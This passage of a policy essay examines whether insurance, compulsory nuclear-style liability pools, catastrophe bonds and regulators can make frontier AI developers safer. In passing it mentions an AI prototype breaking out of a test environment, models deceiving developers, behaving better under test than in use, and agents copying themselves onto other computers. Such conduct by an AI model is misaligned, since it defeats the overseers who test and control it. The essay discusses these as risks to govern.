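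AIUC-1 covers agents that businesses deploy. An insurer could not use it to judge whether a frontier developer's unreleased prototype might break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. An insurer would need a standard that covers training and internal tests as well as finished products. Such a standard could draw on the safety cases that OpenAI has proposed.

Trout and colleagues want underwriters to consider which audit standards a client has met, and want reinsurers to consider requiring some of them as a minimum. A reinsurer can apply the same requirement to many insurers, which makes it harder for one of them to win business by dropping it. But companies may then aim only for the minimum, because once they have the certificate, an extra safeguard that doesn't affect their premium looks like wasted money.

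### Trout's test for whether insurance reduces harm

An insurer can have excellent audits and still make the world more dangerous, because the policy itself encourages carelessness. Trout therefore compares a world with insurance to the same world without it, in which companies still face lawsuits, customers and their own wish to survive. In his model,

net effect = harm that the insurer's efforts prevent − harm that moral hazard adds.

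Suppose an uninsured developer causes an average of $500 million of harm a year. It buys full cover and cuts back on testing, so the average rises to $800 million. If the insurer's audits then bring it down to $350 million, insurance has reduced harm by $150 million, which is a net regulatory effect. If the audits bring it down only to $650 million, insurance has increased harm by $150 million, though the insurer could still truthfully say that its audits prevented $150 million of harm, measured against the $800 million.

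Insurance can help only if something makes the uninsured company too careless. The best-known cause is the judgment-proof problem. If the developer of the imaginary model has only $4 billion to lose, a 20 percent chance of disaster gives it an expected loss of $800 million, so it releases the model for a profit of $1 billion. If it had to buy $10 billion of cover at an accurate price, an early release would add about $2 billion to its premium, so it would wait. But the company would have no reason to buy that much cover unless customers or the law required it.

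Trout finds other causes of carelessness among frontier developers. Safety research is expensive upfront, and competitors can copy much of what it discovers, so each company does too little of it. A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, but the developer that caused it would bear only part of that damage. Founders of young companies tend to be optimists, and in a race, the company most confident in its model's safety is likely to release first. A company may also take more risk because it expects the government to rescue it. An insurer that covered several developers would have reason to spread useful safety research among them and to distrust the most confident of them.

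According to this theory, insurance is most useful against catastrophes that harm third parties, because pressure from customers on developers does little to protect third parties. Insurers now sell nearly the opposite, with some cover for ordinary mistakes by AI agents but exclusions for many of the worst outcomes.

Trout accepts that insurers may not realise this potential. Much depends on who buys the policy, how predictable the risk is, what kind of insurer covers it and how insurers compete. He prefers a specialised monopoly insurer, ideally owned by the developers, that covers a few of them for catastrophic risks. He doesn't expect one to form unless the government intervenes.

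Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which gains if businesses and governments come to see insurance as a safety measure. He discloses this in the article and says the company did not fund the research. He also led the larger *Underwriting the Agent Economy* report, whose contributors include people from insurers, Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, not all of whom endorse everything in it. These interests are good reason for caution about the report's forecast that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030. They matter less for the theory, which readers can check and which doesn't favor the competitive market that most insurance companies would prefer.

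### Abraham and Schwarcz's objection

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who wrote *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), are the best-known critics of the idea that insurers can act as regulators. Trout cites them for cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, failed to coordinate with one another, or charged too little to gain market share. Some insurers encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by hiding information or going through box-checking exercises. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm and sometimes doesn't, but they disagree about how often it does, and therefore about how far lawmakers should rely on it.

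The critics have a strong economic case. An insurer that spends $20 million on a better test for dangerous agents has to recover the cost from its clients, while a competitor can copy the test and charge less. Because insurers can reprice policies every year, they may also find it easier to raise premiums after a bad year than to prevent the next one. Liability insurers lose money only when a claim succeeds, and advising clients to put less in writing might reduce successful claims while making accidents more likely.

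The small number of frontier developers could make insurers' monitoring better or worse. An insurer with five clients could send engineers to all of them for months, which no insurer could do for 50,000 small businesses. But each client would be so valuable that the insurer might hesitate to offend it. Baker and Griffith found that directors' and officers' insurers did little to monitor companies after selling them a policy, even though those insurers had many more clients to choose from.

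### What cyber insurers did and failed to do

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance because in both fields the technology changes quickly and one weakness can affect many companies. Insurers have sold it since the late 1990s. Supporters hoped it would improve security by rewarding careful companies with lower premiums.

For years, cyber insurers mostly did not base premiums on a company's security. In 2019, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues published a study of the cyber policies and pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Many insurers set a simple rate that depended on little more than a company's size and industry, and only some considered particular security measures. A business that improved its defenses might therefore have paid the same premium as before.

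Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, were so common in 2020 and 2021 that cyber insurance claims rose sharply. Insurers raised prices in response, and the broker Marsh reported that US prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 130 percent higher than a year earlier. Insurers also began refusing cover to companies without multi-factor authentication and secure backups, and many companies adopted these measures to get a policy.

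This is good evidence that insurers can improve safety when they are losing money and know a cheap remedy, although it took them about two decades. Once losses eased and more insurers wanted the business, prices fell again and clients could more easily resist costly conditions. An AI insurer may not get a series of moderate losses to learn from, and no equivalent of multi-factor authentication exists to stop a model from deceiving its developer.

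Insurers also covered ransoms, and critics argued that this made insured companies more attractive targets. This is a form of moral hazard in which insurance encourages harmful behavior by people who never bought the policy. An AI insurer could face a similar problem if criminals or opportunistic litigants learned which developers had the most cover.

Semafor presents cyber insurance as a roadmap for AI because insurers lost heavily on mispriced policies, then made the business sustainable by raising premiums, narrowing cover and using better data. But narrower cover protects insurers even if their customers' security doesn't improve, so their recovery in profits is weak evidence that it did.

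Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, draw a more pessimistic lesson in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Their earlier paper with Daniel Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), suggests why cyber insurers learned so little from the claims they paid. It draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others who deal with breaches. After a breach, a company often calls a lawyer first, partly because its insurer recommends one. The lawyer hires the investigators so that their findings may stay confidential in later lawsuits. To protect that confidentiality, lawyers sometimes tell investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, and they limit what the insurer can see.

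The insurer thus pays for an investigation but may not learn what caused the loss. If it doesn't, it can't lower premiums for companies that fixed the cause or warn other clients about it. The same could easily happen after an AI accident, because a developer facing thousands of lawsuits would have even more reason to keep its engineers' conclusions out of court.

Trout and colleagues would let insurers require a structured forensic report before paying a major claim, and they want governments to reduce the legal risk of voluntary reporting. The requirement would help if insurers applied it together, but if only one did, a developer's lawyers would probably advise buying cover elsewhere. A legislature could also protect the report's technical findings from use in lawsuits while keeping the underlying facts available to victims. Aviation has a similar rule in the United States, where courts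 can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a suit for damages.

Cyber insurers took years to ask for basic precautions, even though their market had far more claims and clients than the market for frontier AI developers will have. Insurers therefore probably won't start to regulate AI developers simply because they have sold them policies, although the cyber experience doesn't prove that AI insurance must fail.

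### How to tell whether a policy reduces risk

Someone assessing a developer's insurance should look at what the insurer does before and after an accident, as well as how much it promises to pay.

| | Insurance that probably reduces risk | Insurance that probably only pays |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | Rises after a failed safety test | Depends mainly on revenue |
| Information | The insurer sees internal tests and near misses | The developer fills in a yearly questionnaire |
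| Developer's own share | Large compared with the profit from early release | Too small to affect a decision |
| Conditions | The insurer has refused or delayed cover for a model | Every application ends in a policy |
| Scope | Includes serious harm to strangers | Excludes the worst outcomes |
| After an accident | Engineers at other insured companies learn the cause | Lawyers keep the findings private |

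An insurer's refusal to cover a model is especially good evidence that it examines models closely, because refusing costs it a premium. If an insurer has covered every model a developer ever released, the models may all have been safe enough, or the insurer may never have looked closely. A developer could help outsiders judge by publishing its insurer's safety conditions and the share of each loss that the developer pays itself. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have done so.

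Falling claims are less useful as evidence that insurance reduces harm, because an insurer can also reduce claims by covering fewer kinds of accident. Suppose AI agents cause $1 billion of harm in a year and insurers pay for $400 million of it. If insurers exclude more kinds of accident the next year, their payments could fall to $200 million even as total harm rises to $1.2 billion. A fair test also has to count uninsured harm, and the incident reports that California, New York and Illinois now require from developers could help with that.

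## Designing compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm

Frontier developers can't buy enough insurance to cover a catastrophe, and they have little reason to want it when most of the harm would fall on strangers. A legislature could make them carry it anyway. The United States has required such insurance for nuclear power since 1957, and that scheme is the closest working precedent for AI.

### How American nuclear plants pay for an accident

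Electricity companies at first largely refused to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance against a serious accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage them to build. The act combined $60 million of private insurance with up to $500 million from the government and capped liability for any one accident at the total.

In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with money from the industry. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, the government's obligation for large reactors effectively ended in November 1982, when the 80th such reactor received its licence. The current layers are as follows, with figures from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

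| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own policy | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Payments after an accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge, if that is not enough | The same owners | 5 percent more, or about $750 million |
| Anything above the cap | Nobody automatically | Congress decides |

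The cap is therefore

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion × 1.05 = about $16.3 billion.

Reactor owners pay nothing into the industry layer until an accident uses up the operator's own policy. They then split the cost of damage above $500 million equally among all reactors of at least 100 megawatts, regardless of who caused the accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Owners pay in annual installments of at most about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

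Congress has said it aims for "full and prompt compensation" for harm above the cap, but it has committed only to considering further relief, not to paying any particular sum.

The scheme's one large test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers' adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and litigation came to about $71 million by 2003, according to the NRC. That was about half of the $140 million available from insurers in the first layer, so the industry has not yet had to make its own payments after an accident.

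### Who inspects the plants

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies, sells the $500 million liability policies. Its staff engineers inspect and rate nuclear plants, and the rating can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout reports that this rating tends to agree with the NRC's findings and with a confidential safety index, which suggests that it reflects real differences in safety. But the average site pays only about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the cover. Even double that would be a small expense for a nuclear plant's owner, so the inspections probably improve safety more than the surcharge does.

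The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), instead covers damage to the plants themselves and the cost of cleaning up the site, for which the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance. Members already have good reason to look after their own property, so NEIL, which advocates of an AI mutual often cite, is only indirect evidence that a mutual would prevent harm to third parties.

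The confidential index comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. The commentator Devanney argues that the accident made owners notice that Price-Anderson had turned them into "the effective insurers of each other". According to Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012), one chief executive told his colleagues at the time that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

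INPO sends teams of experienced operators to each plant, scores it, and shows the results to the industry's chief executives in private. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the chief executives' involvement and the bluntness of the reviews. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. NEIL also considers INPO's scores when setting premiums.

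American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s. Trout adds that critical safety incidents fell more than tenfold. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO and the insurers deserve only part of the credit.

Taylor and Wolak identify two conditions that helped discourage nuclear plant owners from taking risks. Regulators limited what a plant could charge for electricity, so its owner had little to gain from taking them. Utilities could also generate power in other ways, so the public could abandon nuclear energy after a bad accident. Banks met neither condition before the 2008 financial crisis. AI developers look more like banks on the first condition, because nobody limits the profit from winning the AI race. They may come to resemble banks on the second too, because the more the economy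 depends on AI, the less a developer has to fear that a competitor's accident will shut down the industry.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Free-market critics object that the cap gives nuclear power an advantage other energy sources lack. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the American think tank AIER, would leave insurance entirely to the market. Horst, in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, likewise treats limits on liability as an implicit subsidy.

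The size of the subsidy depends mostly on how likely a very large accident is. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation alone after the Fukushima disaster would cost 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion. An American accident on that scale would leave roughly $54 billion above the cap. If the chance is one in 100,000 per reactor per year, the expected unpaid harm is $540,000 a year for each reactor. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is $5.4 million, several times the average liability premium for a single-reactor site.

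The NRC replies that the act has cost the public almost nothing, and Trout and colleagues say the government has even made a little money from it. That is true of the cash paid so far, but a government can bear a risk without charging for it even if it has never paid a claim.

A better defence of the cap is that removing it would not produce the missing money. A utility worth $10 billion can't pay $70 billion, even if it is liable for the full amount. Under Price-Anderson, its victims would get about $16 billion, most of it from other companies that would owe nothing under ordinary liability law. The act requires the industry to contribute too little if an accident on the scale of Fukushima is at all likely, but victims may still be better off with it than with unlimited liability for a single bankrupt owner.

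### Which harms, and how much cover

A legislature writing a similar law for AI first has to decide what the insurance must cover. Trout compares two possible mandates.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | All kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
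| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude the worst outcomes | Insurers may not exclude attacks on infrastructure, or biological and similar weapons |
| Who may insure | Anyone, including a developer's own captive | Only financially strong insurers, and no captive that a single developer owns |

Trout prefers the narrow mandate. He expects that under the broad one, several insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes wherever the law allows, and wait for claims before estimating the risk. Businesses would get clearer policies, but nobody would have much reason to study the dangers that most need attention.

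A list of named catastrophes can leave gaps. Suppose the compulsory policy covers only events that do more than $1 billion of harm, and a developer's ordinary insurance stops at $300 million. An accident that does $700 million of harm would leave $400 million uninsured. The law could lower the threshold to where ordinary cover ends, or require developers to prove that they can pay for harm between the two amounts.

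The list should also include harm that begins before release. A nuclear liability policy covers transporting and storing fuel as well as running the reactor, and it pays even if the cause is theft or sabotage. An AI policy would similarly need to cover harm from training runs, internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and stolen models.

No list will include a disaster that nobody foresaw. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout would make AI insurers search regularly for new threats, which would at least give them a chance to charge for a danger before it materialises.

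The amount of cover to require depends partly on how much insurers will sell. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a frontier developer for a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At those rates, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, at least 20 times what the average nuclear site pays for the same amount of cover.

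A law that required $2 billion of insurance immediately might stop frontier development altogether, because no developer could comply. Some people would welcome that, but a legislature that wants a pause should vote for one openly. Trout calls a halt caused by a lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory" and wants the government to help create a new insurer.

Nuclear insurance also gives little reason to expect private cover to grow quickly. In 1957, private insurers offered each site $60 million of cover, equivalent to almost $700 million today. They now offer each site less than that.

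### Who may sell the insurance

The largest technology companies already own captives, which would be their obvious way to comply. But a captive's managers work for the people they are supposed to restrain, so they won't refuse to cover a model the chief executive wants to release. Smaller competitors that couldn't afford a captive would have to pay whatever outside insurers charged. Trout would therefore bar captives owned by a single developer and accept only insurers with a high rating for financial strength.

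He hopes the developers would respond by forming a mutual, which is technically also a captive, but one owned by a group, so no member could control it alone. Members would pay premiums based on their activity and safety record. The mutual would return any surplus to them, so they would all save money when a safety improvement reduced losses across the group. Developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators do for their own safety programs, to ease the shortage of people outside the companies who understand the technology.

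Funding a mutual insurer is not the difficult part. NEIL aims to hold enough to pay two losses at its full limit (NEIL, 2020), and AM Best rates it A. If five developers insured one another for $1 billion each and followed the same rule, their mutual would need $2 billion, or $400 million from each member. Anthropic alone held more than 300 times that share before its IPO.

Governing the mutual would be harder. With five members, any three could outvote the other two, and all five might agree on lax standards because none of them wants to wait 90 days. NEIL had 79 members in 2020, so a few of them could not as easily set the rules for everyone. An AI mutual would need independent directors, probably including some whose reputations, rather than finances, would suffer from a safety failure.

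If the developers failed to cooperate, the government could make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association, a pool like ANI in which each insurer takes part of a risk that none wants alone. Trout expects such a pool to charge more than a mutual and invest less in preventing accidents, so he treats it as a threat to encourage developers to form a mutual. He gives less weight to one advantage of the pool, which is that its owners would make no money from releasing a model early.

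A government fund is the least promising substitute. The United States pays for some oil spills from a fund financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Careful and careless companies pay the same rate, so the fund compensates victims without giving companies a reason to prevent spills.

### Who is liable

If the law lets a developer escape liability for a catastrophe, even a $2 billion liability policy pays the victims nothing, and the insurer has no reason to inspect the developer. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this objection in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, after a draft report for California suggested that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs they cause.

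Most countries with nuclear power make the operator liable regardless of fault, as the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* explains. Many also shield the plant's suppliers from liability. The United States reaches a similar result by having the operator's policy pay for anyone found liable, including a supplier. Victims know whom to claim from, and insurers can put all their capacity into one policy instead of spreading it over dozens of firms that might be liable.

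The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would apply strict liability to frontier developers in the same way. The reason given in its findings is that victims and the businesses that deploy models can neither absorb nor insure losses of this size.

Making only the developer liable works less well when someone else contributed to the harm. In the earlier example, a software firm switched off a safeguard and a criminal then attacked a hospital. If the hospital could sue only the developer, the software firm would have no reason to leave the safeguard on. Trout and colleagues note that a developer who is solely liable can usually recover money from others after it has paid. The victim then doesn't have to work out who did what, and the software firm can still end up paying.

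Insurers favor limits on punitive damages because awards driven by a jury's anger are hard to price. The Price-Anderson Act restricts such damages, though the NRC says it is unclear how far the ban extends. Weil wants more punitive damages, to make developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. A legislature could address both concerns by allowing these awards but forbidding insurers to pay them. California and New York already prohibit insurance for punitive damages in most cases.

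### Paying for losses above the policy

A $2 billion policy would cover a twentieth of the harm from the imaginary model in the first section. A developer could raise more by borrowing from investors through a catastrophe bond, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes to the victims and the investors lose it.

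AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates the price. If investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and want four to six times that as a reward for the uncertainty, the developer pays

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10 to 14 percent a year.

Five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, according to the article. Under the article's proposal, each developer's payments would also depend on an independent index of its safety practices, so careful companies would pay less.

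The discount would be too small to matter much. One developer's share of a $500 million bond is $100 million. Lowering its rate from 14 percent to 10 percent would save it $4 million a year, while delaying the hypothetical model would cost $1 billion.

The bond also needs a trigger that releases the money. A court judgment is accurate but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorized access to more than a certain amount of computing power, would release the money quickly, but it might happen without any harm or fail to happen in a real disaster. A third option is to pay once losses across the industry pass a set amount. Because this trigger doesn't depend on which company was responsible, it avoids disputes over blame but gives each company less incentive to be careful.

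Investors buy hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes don't follow the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI shares on the same day, so buyers would want a higher return or would have to bet against those shares at the same time. Trout and colleagues add that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market, and that investors won't buy them until someone has done the expensive work of assessing the developer. Bonds could therefore add a little money to a scheme that already has inspectors, but not replace inspection.

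*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a catastrophe costs more than the responsible firm can pay, the other developers cover the remainder, with riskier firms paying larger shares. American states use a similar arrangement to protect policyholders when an insurer fails.

Suppose the hypothetical model causes $40 billion of harm and its developer has only $4 billion. The other developers owe the remaining $36 billion, and a rival that accounts for a quarter of their combined risk pays $9 billion. If that rival had known beforehand that the chance of a flaw was 20 percent, its expected loss would have been $1.8 billion, giving it a strong reason to ask about the test results. Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools and agreeing on audits.

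He would ordinarily make the responsible firm spend everything it has before the others pay, so that sharing the loss doesn't make the firm careless. He also worries about bankrupting a firm that is close to an important safety advance, or whose staff might then go to a more reckless competitor. In such cases, the law could start the others' payments earlier and treat them as loans that the firm must repay.

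The formula for dividing the cost among developers is a weaker part of the proposal. Friedman suggests measuring risk by computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to check, but they don't measure how careful a developer is, so a company would owe the same amount whether or not it tested its models for an extra 90 days.

A government could also agree in advance to pay part of any loss above what the industry can afford. Trout and colleagues think it should ask for something in return, such as security requirements or a premium. They cite evidence that the American program that backs terrorism insurance, which charges nothing upfront, has encouraged companies to take less care. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of how useful models are for making weapons, which no private insurer could produce.

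### A pool of five developers

A version of Price-Anderson for AI might have five members, each with $1 billion of its own cover and an obligation to pay up to $20 billion after any member's accident. The money available for one accident would be

$1 billion + 5 × $20 billion = $101 billion.

The other four members' own policies don't count, because they cover only their own accidents.

| | US nuclear power | Pool of five developers |
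|---|---|---|
| Own cover | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Contributors | 95 reactors | 5 developers |
| Most that each pays afterwards | $158 million | $20 billion |
| Total, without the nuclear surcharge | $15.5 billion | $101 billion |
| Lost if one contributor can't pay | 1 percent | 20 percent |

If the imaginary model caused $40 billion of harm, its developer's insurer would pay the first $1 billion and each member, including the developer, would pay $7.8 billion. The developer stands to gain $1 billion by releasing early, so it would wait if it put the chance of a flaw above about 13 percent, compared with the public's threshold of 10 percent. Sharing the loss equally happens to bring the developer close to the right decision here, because it bears about a fifth of the harm and receives a quarter of the benefit.

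That result doesn't hold under strong competition. If waiting would cost the developer $6 billion because a rival would take its customers, it would release whenever the chance of a flaw was below 77 percent. The pool would then depend on pressure from the other four developers, who would each owe $7.8 billion for a release that earned them nothing. A stricter rule could make the responsible developer pay its whole $20 billion before anyone else contributed. Without strong competition, it would then wait whenever the chance of a flaw was above 5 percent, and the total available would still be $101 billion.

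An advantage of having few members is that each has more reason to monitor the others. The owner of a single reactor bears only about 1 percent of the industry's payments, so it gains little by watching another plant closely. Each of five AI developers would bear a fifth, which could justify sending a team of engineers to the other four. The contrast is smaller than it looks in the table, though, because one company can own many reactors. Constellation, the largest American operator, runs about 20 and could owe around $3 billion.

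The disadvantage is that a single member's failure to pay would leave a large shortfall. The developer that caused the disaster is the member most likely to go bankrupt, which would reduce the pool to $81 billion. The others might also be short of money, because governments might suspend frontier AI just as the surviving developers had to pay, much as Japan eventually shut down all its reactors after Fukushima. A safer design would have members set aside part of the $20 billion beforehand. They would lose the use of that money, but this is reasonable because somebody may have to rely on their promise to pay.

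Membership would also be incomplete. An American law could reach any company that sells its models in the United States, but it could hardly reach a foreign developer that publishes a model for anyone to download.

### Can anyone set the premium?

AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of historical data the core challenge of insuring AI. Nuclear insurers had the same problem. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they were charging as if a reactor would suffer serious core damage once in about 400 years of operation. The leading government study of the time estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents, cited by Trout, found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

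This is a striking success, but it may be partly due to luck. Insurers charge extra for uncertainty, so a cautious insurer's premiums will always imply more accidents than it expects. Reactors also change slowly, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model before the insurer finishes its report.

Trout's better argument is that testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour costs little, whereas nobody can test a reactor by melting it down. He also points out that even a crude price has some use. Premiums that rise with a developer's computing use or customer numbers discourage it from expanding too fast, though they don't reward it for being careful. Insurers can also require specific safeguards as a condition of cover without knowing exactly how much each one reduces risk.

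### Secrets, lobbying and the regulator

An inspector from an AI mutual would see how its members train their models, which their competitors would most like to know. Nuclear operators had less to hide from one another when they founded INPO, since most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers. Friedman's example of large American law firms is a closer comparison, because they compete fiercely and still insure one another through mutuals. An AI mutual could employ its own inspectors, ban them from working for a member for some years after they leave, and share the lessons of an accident without the details of the model.

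Antitrust law is the other obstacle to cooperation. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law but doesn't protect boycotts, so a mutual couldn't arbitrarily keep a developer out. But an agreement among five competitors to delay their products probably doesn't count as insurance business. Friedman would write an explicit exemption into the statute. The exemption should be narrow, because the same five companies could use safety rules to exclude a sixth, or vote to delay a rival's harmless model.

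Insurers might also lobby to weaken the liability they cover. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American limits on lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. These points offer little reassurance about a mutual insurer, because the AI developers would own it.

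The liability rule matters more here because courts judge negligence largely by industry custom. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore keep claims down by keeping everyone's standards low, and research that raised those standards would increase the insurer's losses. Strict liability removes this incentive.

A legislature might also decide that it doesn't need to pay for its own inspectors if insurers already inspect developers. Trout accepts that this is a real danger, but replies that private and public regulation can support each other, since an industry polices itself better when it expects the government to step in if it doesn't. The nuclear case supports his reply, but it offers no support for relying on insurance alone. INPO and the insurers worked alongside the NRC, one of the strictest regulators in the country, which could close a plant and, by Taylor and Wolak's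 count, had about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion a year.

### Harm that no policy can cover

The pool's $101 billion would cover 10 percent of a $1 trillion disaster and about 0.6 percent of one as costly as the coronavirus pandemic was to the United States. Victims would still receive some compensation, and developers would still bear a significant loss. But developers' combined payments would be capped at $101 billion, so the judgment-proof problem would return for any larger disaster.

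Human extinction is a different problem because nobody would be left to claim, pay or collect. An insurer that covers a developer for $1 billion therefore needs the same premium whether or not the model might also kill everyone. Not everyone in the industry considers this danger remote, and Friedman cites an estimate by Dario Amodei that puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent.

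Suppose a developer has $50 million for one safety measure. Better security would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 10 percent to 4 percent, and the developer's insurer would reduce the premium by $60 million. Research on models that hide their aims would halve the risk of extinction but wouldn't change the premium. If the developer considers only its insurance costs, it will choose better security.

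The usual reply is that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary and catastrophic harm. For example, stopping agents from copying themselves onto other people's computers reduces ordinary hacking claims and makes a permanent loss of control less likely. Insurance can pay for such precautions, but not for protection against a model that produces no claims until nobody can stop it. Somebody has to be able to forbid such a model without waiting for an insurer to price the risk.

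## Giving regulators the power to inspect, delay or forbid a release

A board controls only its own company, and an insurer that asks too much can lose its client to another insurer. A government can make every developer that sells in its territory wait, so a developer that delays a release need not lose customers to a rival. In the first section's example, a developer with $10 billion of liability would release its model at any chance of a flaw below 60 percent if waiting meant losing customers to a rival. If a regulator made the rival wait too, that threshold would fall to 10 percent, the same as the public's threshold.

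A regulator with the right legal powers can also demand test results and punish anyone who hides them, whereas directors and insurers mostly see what managers choose to show them. The regulator can use these powers before anyone is hurt.

### Developers ask to be slowed down together

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to pause, arguing that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

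On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems design their own successors. The first signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Next Web reported 1,134 first signers in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

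The petition doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had spoken to many signers and said they did not want a pause. Experts told her that no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. That is a little too strong, because Anthropic has since postponed a training run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone, though this is a short delay. Signing the petition also doesn't commit anyone to accept a particular rule.

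In September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to act without waiting for Washington because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. But such an agreement could conflict with antitrust law, and a company that broke it might face no penalty. A statute could solve both problems.

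### What bank and drug regulators can do

Federal examiners work inside the largest American banks all year, reading internal reports, questioning managers and giving each bank a confidential rating. Regulators also require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. This reduces the judgment-proof problem in advance because the owners have something to lose.

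Bank regulators can also punish the people in charge and limit a bank's growth. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve in 2018 barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. It did not lift the limit until 2025. Another regulator banned the former chief executive, John Stumpf, from banking for life. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from adding computing power until it repaired its monitoring. Existing customers would keep their service, so officials might use this power more readily than a ban.

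Drug regulators require a company to prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. In 1960 an American manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly sent the application back for better evidence of safety. Doctors then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

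The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a product is dangerous. The imaginary model has a 20 percent chance of a flaw. A regulator like the FDA would hold it back, because the developer can't show that it is safe. A regulator that had to prove the model dangerous could easily fail to stop its release, because the model probably has no flaw.

A company must also submit its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency can halt the trial. An equivalent rule for AI would cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

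Neither system transfers neatly to AI. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, while OpenAI went from previewing GPT-5.6 to releasing GPT-6.2 in about five. Trials before sale also miss some dangers. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An AI model that behaves better during tests than in use could be even harder to judge in advance. Regulators therefore have a reason to keep inspecting models after release, as supervisors do with banks, but they also have to act on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023.

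| Power | Banks | Drugs | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | To open a bank | To sell each drug | No statute requires it in the US or EU |
| Inspection | Continuous at the largest banks | Trial data and factories | EU can evaluate models; Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 |
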